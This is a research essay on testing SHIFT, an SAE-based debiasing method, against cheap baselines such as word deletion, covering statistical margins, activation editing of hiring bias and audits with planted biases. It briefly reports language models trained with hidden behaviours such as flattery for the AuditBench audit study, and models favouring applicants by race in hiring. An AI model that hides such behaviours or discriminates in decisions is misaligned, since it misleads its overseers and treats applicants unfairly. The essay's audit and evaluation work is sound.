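Marks, commenting on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, wrote that word deletion "gets similar performance to SHIFT". Testing such a claim requires first deciding how large a difference would still count as similar.

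A nonsignificant difference does not show that two methods perform equally well, because small experiments usually give nonsignificant results. With only 200 biographies and the same percentages, the margin in the example would be about 3.3 points. The difference would not be significant, but SHIFT could still be 2.7 points better.

A better approach is to set a margin before the test and check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger loss of accuracy. Suppose a user would accept word deletion if it were at most 1 point less accurate than SHIFT. In the test with 2,000 biographies, the interval for word deletion's accuracy minus SHIFT's runs from −0.5 to 1.7 points. Its lower end is above −1, so the test shows that word deletion is within the accepted margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. The test doesn't show that the two methods are within 1 point of each other, since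 word deletion could be up to 1.7 points better, but someone deciding whether SHIFT is worth the extra effort doesn't need to know whether they are.

Including the variation between training runs changes the conclusion. The interval becomes about −1.5 to 2.7 points, so a loss of more than 1 point is possible and non-inferiority has not been shown. Adding training runs would narrow the interval more than adding test texts, because most of the uncertainty comes from training.

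### How large a gain would justify the cost

Since SHIFT costs more than word deletion, a user also needs to know how much better it would have to be. One way to find the required gain is to work out when the errors avoided would pay for the extra work:

required gain = extra cost / (number of texts × cost of one error)

Suppose SHIFT costs $600 more than word deletion, mostly for the time spent reading latents, and each wrong label costs $1 to correct. To break even, SHIFT would have to make 600 fewer errors than word deletion. That is 3 percentage points more accuracy on 20,000 biographies, or 0.06 points on a million.

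In the example with 2,000 test biographies, ignoring variation between runs, SHIFT is at most 0.5 points better than word deletion. That rules out the 3-point gain required for the smaller job, so word deletion is the better choice there. The gain required for the larger job lies inside the interval, so the test is too small to show which method is the better choice.

This calculation treats all errors alike. If errors about male nurses and female professors do more harm because they reinforce a stereotype, the user could weight them more heavily or set the required gain in worst-group accuracy. Either way, the user should write down the measure and the threshold before the test. Otherwise, advocates and sceptics of SHIFT could choose thresholds afterwards that suit their views, such as 0.5 points for an advocate or more than 3 for a sceptic.

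### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A classifier's worst-group accuracy also depends on how much evidence it requires before it gives each answer, and this can be changed without retraining. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply the classifier's score for each class by a constant and pick the class with the highest result. With two classes, this just moves the threshold. If a photograph has probability p of showing blond hair, and the score for "blond" is multiplied by s, the classifier answers "blond" when

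s · p > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + s).

With s = 4, the threshold drops from 50% to 20%. The classifier then identifies more of the blond men that an ordinary classifier tends to miss, but it also mislabels more dark-haired people as blond.

Seo and Han chose the constants on validation data with group labels and applied them to several methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after rescaling, averaged over three runs.

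| Method | Hair: before | Hair: after | Comments: before | Comments: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 34.5 | 82.8 | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| JTT | 75.1 | 82.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Reweighting groups | 88.6 | 90.0 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| gDRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 |

On the hair photographs, JTT beat ordinary training by 40.6 points before rescaling and by 0.1 points after it. On the toxic comments, group reweighting's lead fell from 10.2 points to 0.5. Moving the threshold could therefore have achieved much of what these methods did. But on the bird photographs, gDRO still led ordinary training by 7.5 points after rescaling (89.1% against 81.6%).

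Rescaling needs some examples with group labels. With 1% of the validation set, worst-group accuracy on the hair photographs averaged 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs was 10.3 points. Seo and Han also report the best average accuracy after rescaling, which was 95.8% for ordinary training on the hair photographs. They chose the constants separately for each measure, so one setting may not give both the 95.8% average accuracy and the 82.8% worst-group accuracy.

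Trying many constants and plotting worst-group accuracy against average accuracy shows which combinations of the two a method can reach. One method is better if its curve lies above the other's throughout. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much average accuracy the user will give up. Seo and Han summarise a curve as a single number, the *robust coverage*. For each of 1,000 evenly spaced levels of average accuracy, they find the highest worst-group accuracy available at that level or above, then average the results. On the hair photographs, ordinary training scores 83.0, JTT 77.3 and gDRO 87.3, so by this measure JTT is worse than no intervention.

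This measure includes levels of average accuracy that nobody would accept. At low levels, the accuracy requirement excludes nothing, so much of the total just repeats the highest worst-group accuracy on the curve. The part of the curve above a useful minimum, such as 90% average accuracy, is more informative.

Moving the threshold would not help the original professor-and-nurse probe on Pythia. Its accuracy was 24.4% on one of the two groups that break the gender pattern (male nurses and female professors) and, by the published averages, about 24.6% on the other. Lowering the threshold for "nurse" would raise accuracy on male nurses but reduce it on female professors.

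Without retraining, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy on Gemma was 50.0%, while the published averages imply roughly 99% accuracy on the other group that breaks the pattern. This gap suggests that the classifier gave one of the two answers far too often. Setting latents to zero can cause this because it removes their usual contribution to the probe's total, which shifts the total relative to the threshold.

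Some of the improvement from retraining on Gemma may therefore have come from correcting the threshold. One could test this by taking held-out biased biographies with equal numbers of nurses and professors, and moving the threshold until the ablated classifier labels half of them as nurses. This would need no balanced data, so it would be within SHIFT's rules. A fair comparison would make the same adjustment to word deletion. It would also vary the strength of each method, by changing the number of latents ablated and the length of the word list.

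## Testing where the cheap alternative should fail

In his comment on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Marks rejected the defence that the biographies merely happened to suit word deletion. The defence has three premises:

1. On the biographies, word deletion matched SHIFT because a few words carried most of the information about gender.
2. On other tasks, the unwanted signal will not lie in a few words, so word deletion will fail.
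3. There is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on those tasks.

The conclusion is that SHIFT will beat word deletion on those other tasks.

The evidence for the first premise is good. The second is true of some tasks, but the failure of a pronoun list isn't enough reason to use SHIFT. A longer list might still work, or a language model could rewrite the text.

The premise about SHIFT is the weakest, because we can't tell from its score on the biographies whether it does more than delete words. Suppose SHIFT had a 90% chance of doing well on the biographies whether it can remove any kind of signal or only words. Its success then wouldn't change the odds between those two explanations.

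SHIFT could also fail on a subtler signal. The SAE may have no latent for the signal, or the signal may be spread over hundreds of latents, each with too small an effect to pass the threshold. One latent may also respond to both the signal and the task, so the person inspecting it must either leave some of the signal in or remove information the task needs.

### Deleting the words first, then running SHIFT

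A useful experiment would be to train a classifier with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. Average accuracies for three of these four conditions already exist for layer 4 of Pythia-70M.

| | Gendered words left in | Gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Without SHIFT | 61.9 | 86.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | unknown |

The quantity of interest is what SHIFT adds after deletion:

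gain = A(both) − A(deletion)

Layer 4 suits this test better than layer 1 because the oracle's 93.0% leaves SHIFT 6.5 points to gain after deletion. Checking whether the two methods' separate gains add up would be a mistake, because deletion gains 24.6 points and SHIFT 31.2, and the combination would have to reach an impossible 117.7%.

The experimenter has to rerun all of SHIFT on the edited text, with a new biased probe, a new ranking of latents and a new inspection. If the experimenter reused the original 55 latents, SHIFT would seem to add little simply because many of them, the ones for "she" and "he", would hardly ever be active.

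The experimenter should also try more than one word list, because SHIFT could improve on the first list merely by catching words that list left out.

| What SHIFT removes | Gain after deleting pronouns and titles | Gain after also deleting names and family words |
|---|---|---|
| Only what pronouns and titles convey | None | None |
| What individual words convey, including words missing from a short list | Some | Little or none |
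| Information that depends on context as well | Some | Some |

The published figures count slightly against the first row, since SHIFT scored 6.6 points higher than deletion at layer 4. But the deletion experiment left first names in place, so the second row would explain the difference just as well. If the second row is right, SHIFT in effect compiles a better word list. That could be useful, but it wouldn't support the claim that SHIFT works where lists fail.

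### A signal that no word list captures

The other experiment uses a task on which deletion should fail. Marks suggested the Amazon reviews that Karvonen and colleagues used, in which the classifier must recognise the product category and ignore whether the review is positive. The biased set might contain only positive book reviews and negative CD reviews.

People express approval in far more ways than they express gender, and some of the words they use also help identify the product. "Catchy" is praise, but it also suggests that the product is music, so deleting it removes some of the evidence for the right answer along with some of the unwanted signal.

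Word deletion still deserves a serious attempt here. The experimenter could train a simple word-counting classifier on reviews from other product categories to predict whether a review is positive, then delete the few hundred words with the largest weights and test whether a second classifier can still predict sentiment from the edited reviews. If it can't, a word list captures the signal and the task is no harder than the biographies. A stricter version would put the signal in the word order, as in "the sequel is better than the original" and "the original is better than the sequel", which contain the same words.

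If SHIFT can remove more than words, it should come close to the oracle on such a task while deletion falls well short. If SHIFT only deletes words, both should fall short by about the same amount. If both do well, the task was too easy. If both do badly, SHIFT might still work with a better SAE, but the claim that there is no reason to expect it to fail would no longer hold.

Nobody appears to have published either experiment. The automated version of SHIFT has been run on the reviews only to compare SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues used only Gemma-2-2B for this, because probes on Pythia-70M were poor at recognising the product category.

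The word-deletion post's author would prefer tests closer to the problems that motivate this research. One test would be to improve a probe that detects deception by a language model. Another would be to stop a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, from favouring flattering answers over correct ones. Both depend on concepts that are hard to reduce to a list of words.

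### Hiring decisions, where instructions failed

The closest thing to a test of the defence uses a different method and a different simple baseline. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide whether a job applicant should get an interview. The baseline was a prompt instruction not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work.

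They took 111 real IT resumes and made versions that differed only in the applicant's name, pronouns and email address, which signalled race and gender. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with the same resumes, such as Black and White applicants. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fairness.

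These instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompt the name of a company, such as Meta, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's bias in favour of Black applicants rose from about 2 points to more than 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Removing all diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

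Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the bias to 4 points or less (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4). Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back to roughly 5 to 8 points. The explanations never mentioned race or gender. All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the size of the bias may well differ in current ones.

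Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four models whose weights are public. Their method, *affine concept editing*, moves an activation to a neutral point along a direction for race and another for gender. For race, let r₊ and r₋ be the average activations on texts about White and Black people, and let σ be the standard deviation of each number in the activations. The direction is

u = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), rescaled to length 1,

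the neutral point is halfway between the two groups,

b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u),

and the edit replaces each activation *v* with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

If the White average lies at 5 along this direction and the Black average at 3, the neutral point is 4, and the edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction. Ordinary ablation would move them all to 0, which may be far outside the model's normal range. In early trials, ordinary ablation damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The edit applies to race and gender together, at every token and every layer.

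The directions came from an artificial dataset of short decision scenarios, not from the resumes, so the experiment also tested whether they transfer. In another version, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership in a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one.

The table gives the race bias in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers indicate bias in favour of Black applicants. The last column is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

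| Model | Simple prompt | Meta details | Meta details, edited | College | College, edited | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 | −2.2 | −3.7 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the edit kept bias below 2.5% in every setting. That holds for averages over the four instructions, where opposite biases cancel. With single instructions, the bias after editing reached 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. Ignoring direction, the race bias for Mistral with the Meta details averaged 1.9 points after editing, still a large improvement on 11.6.

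### The missing rivals and controls

The main experiment shows that instructions can fail, but it gives no evidence that deleting the demographic details would fail. Two versions of a resume differ only in the name, pronouns and email address, so a script that removed these would give the model the same text twice. Apart from any randomness in the model's answers, the measured bias would be zero, which is lower than the edit achieved. Karvonen and Marks did not include this baseline.

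The college experiment is more informative because the names are already gone. It compares deletion alone with deletion plus an edit to the activations, and the edit clearly added something. A defender of SHIFT could fairly cite this as evidence that editing activations can remove a signal that a list of names misses, but a script that replaced each college's name with "a university" would again produce identical resumes.

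Clues to ethnicity and gender are harder to remove from real resumes. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on resumes without names and found that the languages an applicant speaks were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. An employer may need some of this information, so deleting all of it could make the resume less useful. Running the crossed experiment on resumes like these, with name removal and the edit, would properly test both methods.

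Karvonen and Marks also report no control with random directions, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from disturbing the models in general. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, by subtracting a learned direction from the activations of two large models. The bias score fell by 26% to 32%, but random directions also reduced it, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned for one family of biases also worked about as well on the others.

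Hiring bias may behave differently, and Mistral's nearly unchanged MMLU score suggests that the edit did little general damage to that model. The result for Gemma-3 12B is more worrying. With the Meta details, it accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Removing a preference for one group shouldn't raise both groups' rates above the favoured group's old rate, so the edit must have made the model more lenient for some other reason, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias.

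The missing control also affects the college result. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige or region as well as race. Their strongest evidence that race caused the gap is that the race edit removed it. This inference assumes that the edit acts specifically on race, and a random-direction control would help test that assumption.

Even a complete set of controls would not give the defence of SHIFT enough support, because affine concept editing is a different method. It uses no SAE, and it requires someone to name the unwanted attribute and supply examples of each group. It is closely related to removing the mean difference, one of the simple baselines that SHIFT should have to beat.

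### Race subspaces that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, artificial profiles of university and job applicants, with names that suggested one of four races. For each set of qualifications, they took the standard deviation of the model's four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), then averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. The score runs from 0, when race never changes the decision, to 50.

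Instructions did badly here even without realistic details. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score on the hiring task from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other instructions lowered the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every candidate.

Nguyen and Tan searched for a *race subspace*, a set of directions that together encode race. They looked for directions along which copying the activations from one applicant to another should change the decision just as swapping the names would. The best subspaces for Gemma had 500 dimensions out of 2,048 and predicted the effect of a swap about 85% of the time. Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants cut Gemma's bias score by 57% on admissions (from 13.5 to 5.8) and by 38% on hiring (from 8.6 to 5.3). For LLaMA, the same replacement cut bias by 32% on admissions but did not work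 on hiring.

They did include random controls. Removing a random subspace of 500 dimensions made Gemma reject every applicant, which shows how destructive such a large edit can be. But the main method averages the values instead of removing them, so averaging within a random subspace would have been a better comparison.

They then took the subspace from the admissions task and tried it in other settings.

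| Setting | Bias score, original | Race averaging | Best control | Change in acceptance rate with race averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4 points |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37 points |
| Race stated explicitly | 22.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | +21 points |

The bias scores alone make the transfer look more successful than it was. With the bulleted list, Gemma went from accepting about 41% of applicants to about 4%, which left little room for a racial gap in acceptances. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging all the activations at that layer did about as well as averaging only the race subspace. Even on the hiring task, where transfer worked best, removing a random subspace achieved almost three quarters of the reduction.

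Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and chose their artificial dataset partly to see whether their directions would transfer better. The directions did transfer better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why. Karvonen and Marks used models roughly four to fourteen times larger and moved activations along one direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at a single layer, and only at the last token. Running both methods on the same models and prompts would show whether the method or the model made the difference.

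### Follow-up work in 2026

Several papers from 2026 offer evidence about the bias that Karvonen and Marks found, but not about their remedy. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested six models on three tasks, and every gender or race bias it detected favoured women or minority groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* also reports an advantage for female and Black candidates, which was much larger in models trained to follow instructions than in models without that training. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an audit of fourteen models with 6,007 real job postings, only one model favoured White-sounding names. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups on a similar task. The direction of the bias therefore seems fairly well established for many models, but its size depends on the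 model and the prompt.

No one appears to have repeated the hiring experiment with the missing baselines. The closest extension is *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026), which studied film recommendations in conversations that hint at the user's race, gender or age without stating it, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Such hints are closer to a signal that no short list captures. Yan, Wu and Le computed a direction from the difference between conversations with and without these hints, and removed it from the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared this with an instruction to ignore demographics and with a random direction.

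In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction lowered the share of recommended films associated with the hinted race by 12.8 points in conversations that also hinted at age. Removing a random direction raised it by 0.1 points. This control, which Karvonen and Marks left out, suggests that the learned direction mattered. By a second measure, based on the similarity of plot summaries, removing the race direction also had a much larger effect than the instruction.

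However, those results come from the strongest setting, α = 5, which does more than remove the activation's component along the direction. The edit multiplies that component by 1 − α, so α = 1 removes it, while α = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. The edit was also often unselective. It significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 combinations of model, hints and target, and it left the other attribute's content alone in only three of those seven. In the Qwen example, recommendations associated with the user's age fell by about 10 points along with those associated with race.

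Yan and colleagues also can't tell whether they removed an inference about the user or just the topic. A model that recommends a film about Kwanzaa after the user mentions Kwanzaa may be following the topic. They name LEACE as a stronger baseline for future work. They didn't check whether a probe could still recover the attribute after the edit. They also didn't try the equivalent of word deletion, which is using a language model to remove the hints from the conversation before it reaches the recommender.

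## Testing whether the method finds biases nobody had noticed

Unlike word deletion, SHIFT could in principle reveal a bias that nobody suspected. The experiment on biographies didn't test this, because Marks and colleagues already knew about the gender bias. A separate test should compare SHIFT with other ways of looking for unknown signals.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs in general deserve this separate test. They say SAEs have mostly lost to simple methods when someone names the concept in advance, but have done well when the task is to find out which concepts matter. One of their two main examples of success is a method they developed themselves.

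### Finding, judging and removing

A complete debiasing method has three stages: finding candidate signals, judging which are unwanted, and removing those. In SHIFT, latents are ranked to find candidates, a person judges them, and the unwanted ones are ablated. Word deletion covers only the removal stage. An experimenter can learn what each stage contributes by varying it and holding the other two fixed.

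| Stage | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | SHIFT's latents, a ranked word list, or patterns proposed by a language model | The judges, their time and the removal method |
| Judging | A person, a language model, or no judge (every candidate goes) | The list of candidates and the removal method |
| Removing | Ablation, word deletion or linear erasure | The signal to remove, such as gender |

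The comparison of SHIFT with word deletion on the biographies belongs in the last row. The first row is harder to test because latents and words are different units, and one can't ablate a word or delete a latent from a text. To get around this, the judges could describe each unwanted signal in plain language, and someone who doesn't know which finder produced each description could then apply the same removal method to every signal.

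### Ranking words by their association with the label

The cheapest finder counts words. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how common a label is among texts that contain a word with how common it is overall:

PMI(w, y) = log₂( P(y | w) / P(y) )

Suppose half the biographies in the biased set are about nurses, as are 98% of those containing "she" and 98% of those containing "nursing". Both words then score log₂(0.98/0.5), or about 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. A word unrelated to the profession scores about 0.

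The score ranks rare words too high. A surname that occurs only in one nurse's biography scores 1, which puts it above "she". Multiplying by frequency can overcorrect, as Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found with two-word phrases in a dataset of sentence pairs. Among the phrases associated with contradiction, "in the" came first, although only 42% of the pairs containing it were contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. Multiplying by the logarithm of the frequency instead would give the surname a score of zero, because log 1 = 0. In the sentence-pair dataset, this put "nobody is" first, and each of the top fifteen phrases predicted contradiction at least 83% of the time.

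No such formula can separate "she" from "nursing", so a person or a language model has to judge which word is unwanted, as in SHIFT's second step. But anyone reading down the list would probably notice gender within minutes. They could then delete the gendered words, which makes this a complete method that needs no advance knowledge of the bias. Neither Marks and colleagues' paper nor the word-deletion post tests this method. It would probably find the same bias as SHIFT on these biographies.

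A word list describes the training data, but the classifier may ignore some of the words on it. SHIFT ranks latents by their effect on the classifier. A simpler equivalent is to delete each high-ranking word on the list in turn and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

### UNMASK: patterns proposed by a language model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used language models to find biases and compared the result with word statistics. They showed GPT-4o 5,000 training texts in small batches, without labels, and asked for surface patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking for words from a list of religions. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines.

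Ravuru and Srivastava then used the labels for the first time, testing each pattern's association with each label on 70% of the texts and again on the other 30%. To qualify, a pattern had to have a statistically significant association both times and raise the odds of the label by a factor of at least 1.5. They kept the ten best. On the toxic-comment dataset, 1,695 proposals yielded 223 distinct, working patterns, of which ten were kept.

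To check whether a classifier uses a pattern, they had GPT-4o edit texts so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. They then measured the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label *y*:

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

A pattern passed if the probability fell by more than 3 points on average and the fall was significant. In a human audit of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

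On sentence pairs, nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. The pattern that failed for both was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, probably because the test was too small. It failed the significance test with only 27 pairs of texts, which Ravuru and Srivastava estimate gave a 34% chance of detecting the effect. Its average effect of 7.4 points was larger than that of two patterns that passed for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava instead take the failure as evidence that a classifier can ignore a strong correlation, since this pattern had the strongest association of all ten.

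The causal check also can't replace a judge. On toxic comments, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. UNMASK counts this as a shortcut, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. On film reviews, all thirteen patterns tested were lists of words for praise or criticism, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the task measures such words, but the same is true of insults and toxicity. A more likely explanation is that a review that is still negative without "terrible" contains other negative words.

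### The comparison of finders

Ravuru and Srivastava used the same removal method for every finder. They retrained BERT's last layer on comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, balanced according to the patterns each finder had produced. The worst group is the lowest-scoring of sixteen, one for each combination of label and identity. There are eight identities, such as Muslim or female. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

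| Finder | Worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
| Top ten words by PMI | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| PMI words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| Prompted language model, no tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

The validated word list achieved about 70% of UNMASK's improvement over ordinary training. The statistical tests improved the word list's result by 3.4 points, about as much as UNMASK's remaining 3.7-point lead.

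Even that last gap partly reflects a stricter causal check, which UNMASK's patterns went through and the word list did not. The reported UNMASK result uses only the nine patterns that passed. With all ten, UNMASK scored 70.7%, a lead of 2.5 points. The main RoBERTa results use all ten patterns, and in both cases the reported set is the one with the higher test score. With three runs per finder, a rough 95% interval for the larger, nine-pattern lead is about −0.5 to 8 points.

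The word ranking was also unfiltered, whereas GPT-4o was prompted to leave out patterns essential to the task. All of PMI's top ten words were insults, and none referred to any of the eight identities, while UNMASK's patterns covered six (all but male and female). A person who skipped the insults and read further down the PMI list might have reached "Muslim" or "gay".

The ranking changed with a different removal method, *product of experts*, which trains a small model on the listed patterns alone so that the main model learns to rely on them less. UNMASK's worst-group accuracy was then 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for plain PMI. For each of the eight identities, UNMASK did better on non-toxic comments and worse on toxic ones than the average of the three simpler finders. The four finders' average accuracies over the sixteen groups were within 0.6 points of one another, so the ranking mostly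 reflected which group happened to be worst.

UNMASK led again with product of experts on sentence pairs. On a test for models that rely on shared words, it scored 63.8%, while the simpler finders each scored about 60.5%. On the part of the test that targets this shortcut most directly, UNMASK scored 54.3% and the simpler finders about 40%. But the simpler finders had one run each, and UNMASK's three runs on that part ranged from 37.4% to 74.7%.

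UNMASK is cheap enough to be a serious alternative to SHIFT. Finding the patterns and generating the edits for the sentence pairs cost $9.54 in model fees, which is less than most people would charge to read latents for an hour.

### SAEs as finders

Ravuru and Srivastava did not include an SAE in their comparison, but Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared one with other finders for a different purpose in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. Across three real datasets, 45 of their 60 descriptions were significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for each of three rival methods. On artificial data with known answers, their method's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was at least 0.06 higher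 than the rivals'.

This is good evidence that an SAE can propose useful candidates. But the method looks for signals in the data, as PMI does, and counts any predictive signal as a success. In the biased set, "mentions nursing" would count as much as "refers to a woman".

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power can be lost when a description replaces a latent. Let S be the difference in the average outcome (from 0 to 1) between texts with and without a signal. Then

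S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the signal)

Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's activity. The denominator of δ uses the description or the latent, whichever is absent from fewer texts. Suppose a latent for women is active in half the biographies and has S = 0.9. If precision and recall are both 80%, δ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the description's S is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5. For a signal as common as gender, testing the description directly on labelled texts is safer.

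Peng and colleagues point out that such a test is always possible once someone has named the concept, so an unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to find signals than when it is used to remove them. A missing latent is a bigger problem, because nobody can test a signal that the finder never found. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tried on artificial data missed nearly all the rarer features.

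Studies with real users haven't yet measured whether a method finds biases nobody had noticed. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool that ranks latents by the predictions and errors a classifier makes on the texts that activate them. Five doctoral students each spent 30 minutes using it to explore a news classifier. The students found the rankings helpful, although some doubted the quality of the sparse autoencoder. Nobody had established which biases the classifier had, so there was no way to count how many the students missed.

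### Planting a bias

An experimenter who plants a bias knows what the method should find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted biases by adding a tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to the images of one class. They counted a model as biased only if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time.

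They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation of the model's behaviour, and others saw only its predictions. Among people who had no warning about spurious signals, the median rating of the biased model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none, so no method led them to clearly reject it. With a warning, one method lowered the median to 2. With another, which showed influential training images, the median was 3 for both biased and sound models, so a test also needs classifiers with no planted bias for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods.

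*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger blind test on 56 language models, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattery. The investigator was also a language model, limited to a fixed amount of text and ten guesses at the end. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit, but the SAE tool only covered activations on fifty generic prompts, so it could easily have missed behaviours that appear in special situations.

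Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could uncover good evidence without helping the investigator. A test should therefore record both whether the planted signal is among a finder's candidates and whether the inspector names it.

For SHIFT, an experimenter could train forty probes on biographies balanced for gender and plant a signal in the training data for twenty of the probes. Some signals should be single words, such as a city, and others spread over the text, such as an enthusiastic tone. Each inspector would get SHIFT's latents, a ranked word list, patterns from a language model, or a sample of texts with the probe's answers. The inspectors wouldn't know what the signals were or how many probes had one.

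Three measures matter:

- Recall is the share of planted signals that the inspectors name.
- A false alarm is a named signal that makes no difference to the probe when the experimenter adds or removes it. An unplanned bias that does make a difference is a genuine discovery.
- Hours include the time spent reading candidates that lead nowhere.

Recall alone would reward an inspector who flags everything, as Marks and colleagues nearly did on Gemma.

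Suppose SHIFT's inspectors name 14 of the 20 signals and spend two hours on each probe, while the word list's inspectors name 12 and spend half an hour. SHIFT takes 80 hours in total, or 5.7 hours per signal found, and the word list takes 20, or 1.7 per signal. The difference in recall could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference between 60% and 70% with 80% power would take about 350 planted probes per finder. That is too many for human inspectors, but language models could do most of the inspections and people could repeat a sample of them.

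Planted biases may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary with how the experimenters trained them into the model. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but most of its advantage disappeared on the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations. An experimenter using biographies can avoid artificial text by selecting real ones in which the signal and the profession coincide, as Marks and colleagues did with gender.

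## How interpretability methods have fared against cheap baselines

SHIFT's tie with word deletion is a fairly good result for a method built on SAEs, since such methods have lost to simpler ones in most careful comparisons. But most of these comparisons give the simpler method labelled examples of the concept in question, which SHIFT doesn't use. They are therefore better evidence about the SAEs inside SHIFT than about SHIFT as a whole.

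### Classifying text from a few latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran one of the widest comparisons, covering 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained all the probes on the same labelled texts, using Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. Five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, used the raw activations, and the researchers chose among ten settings for each.

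The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

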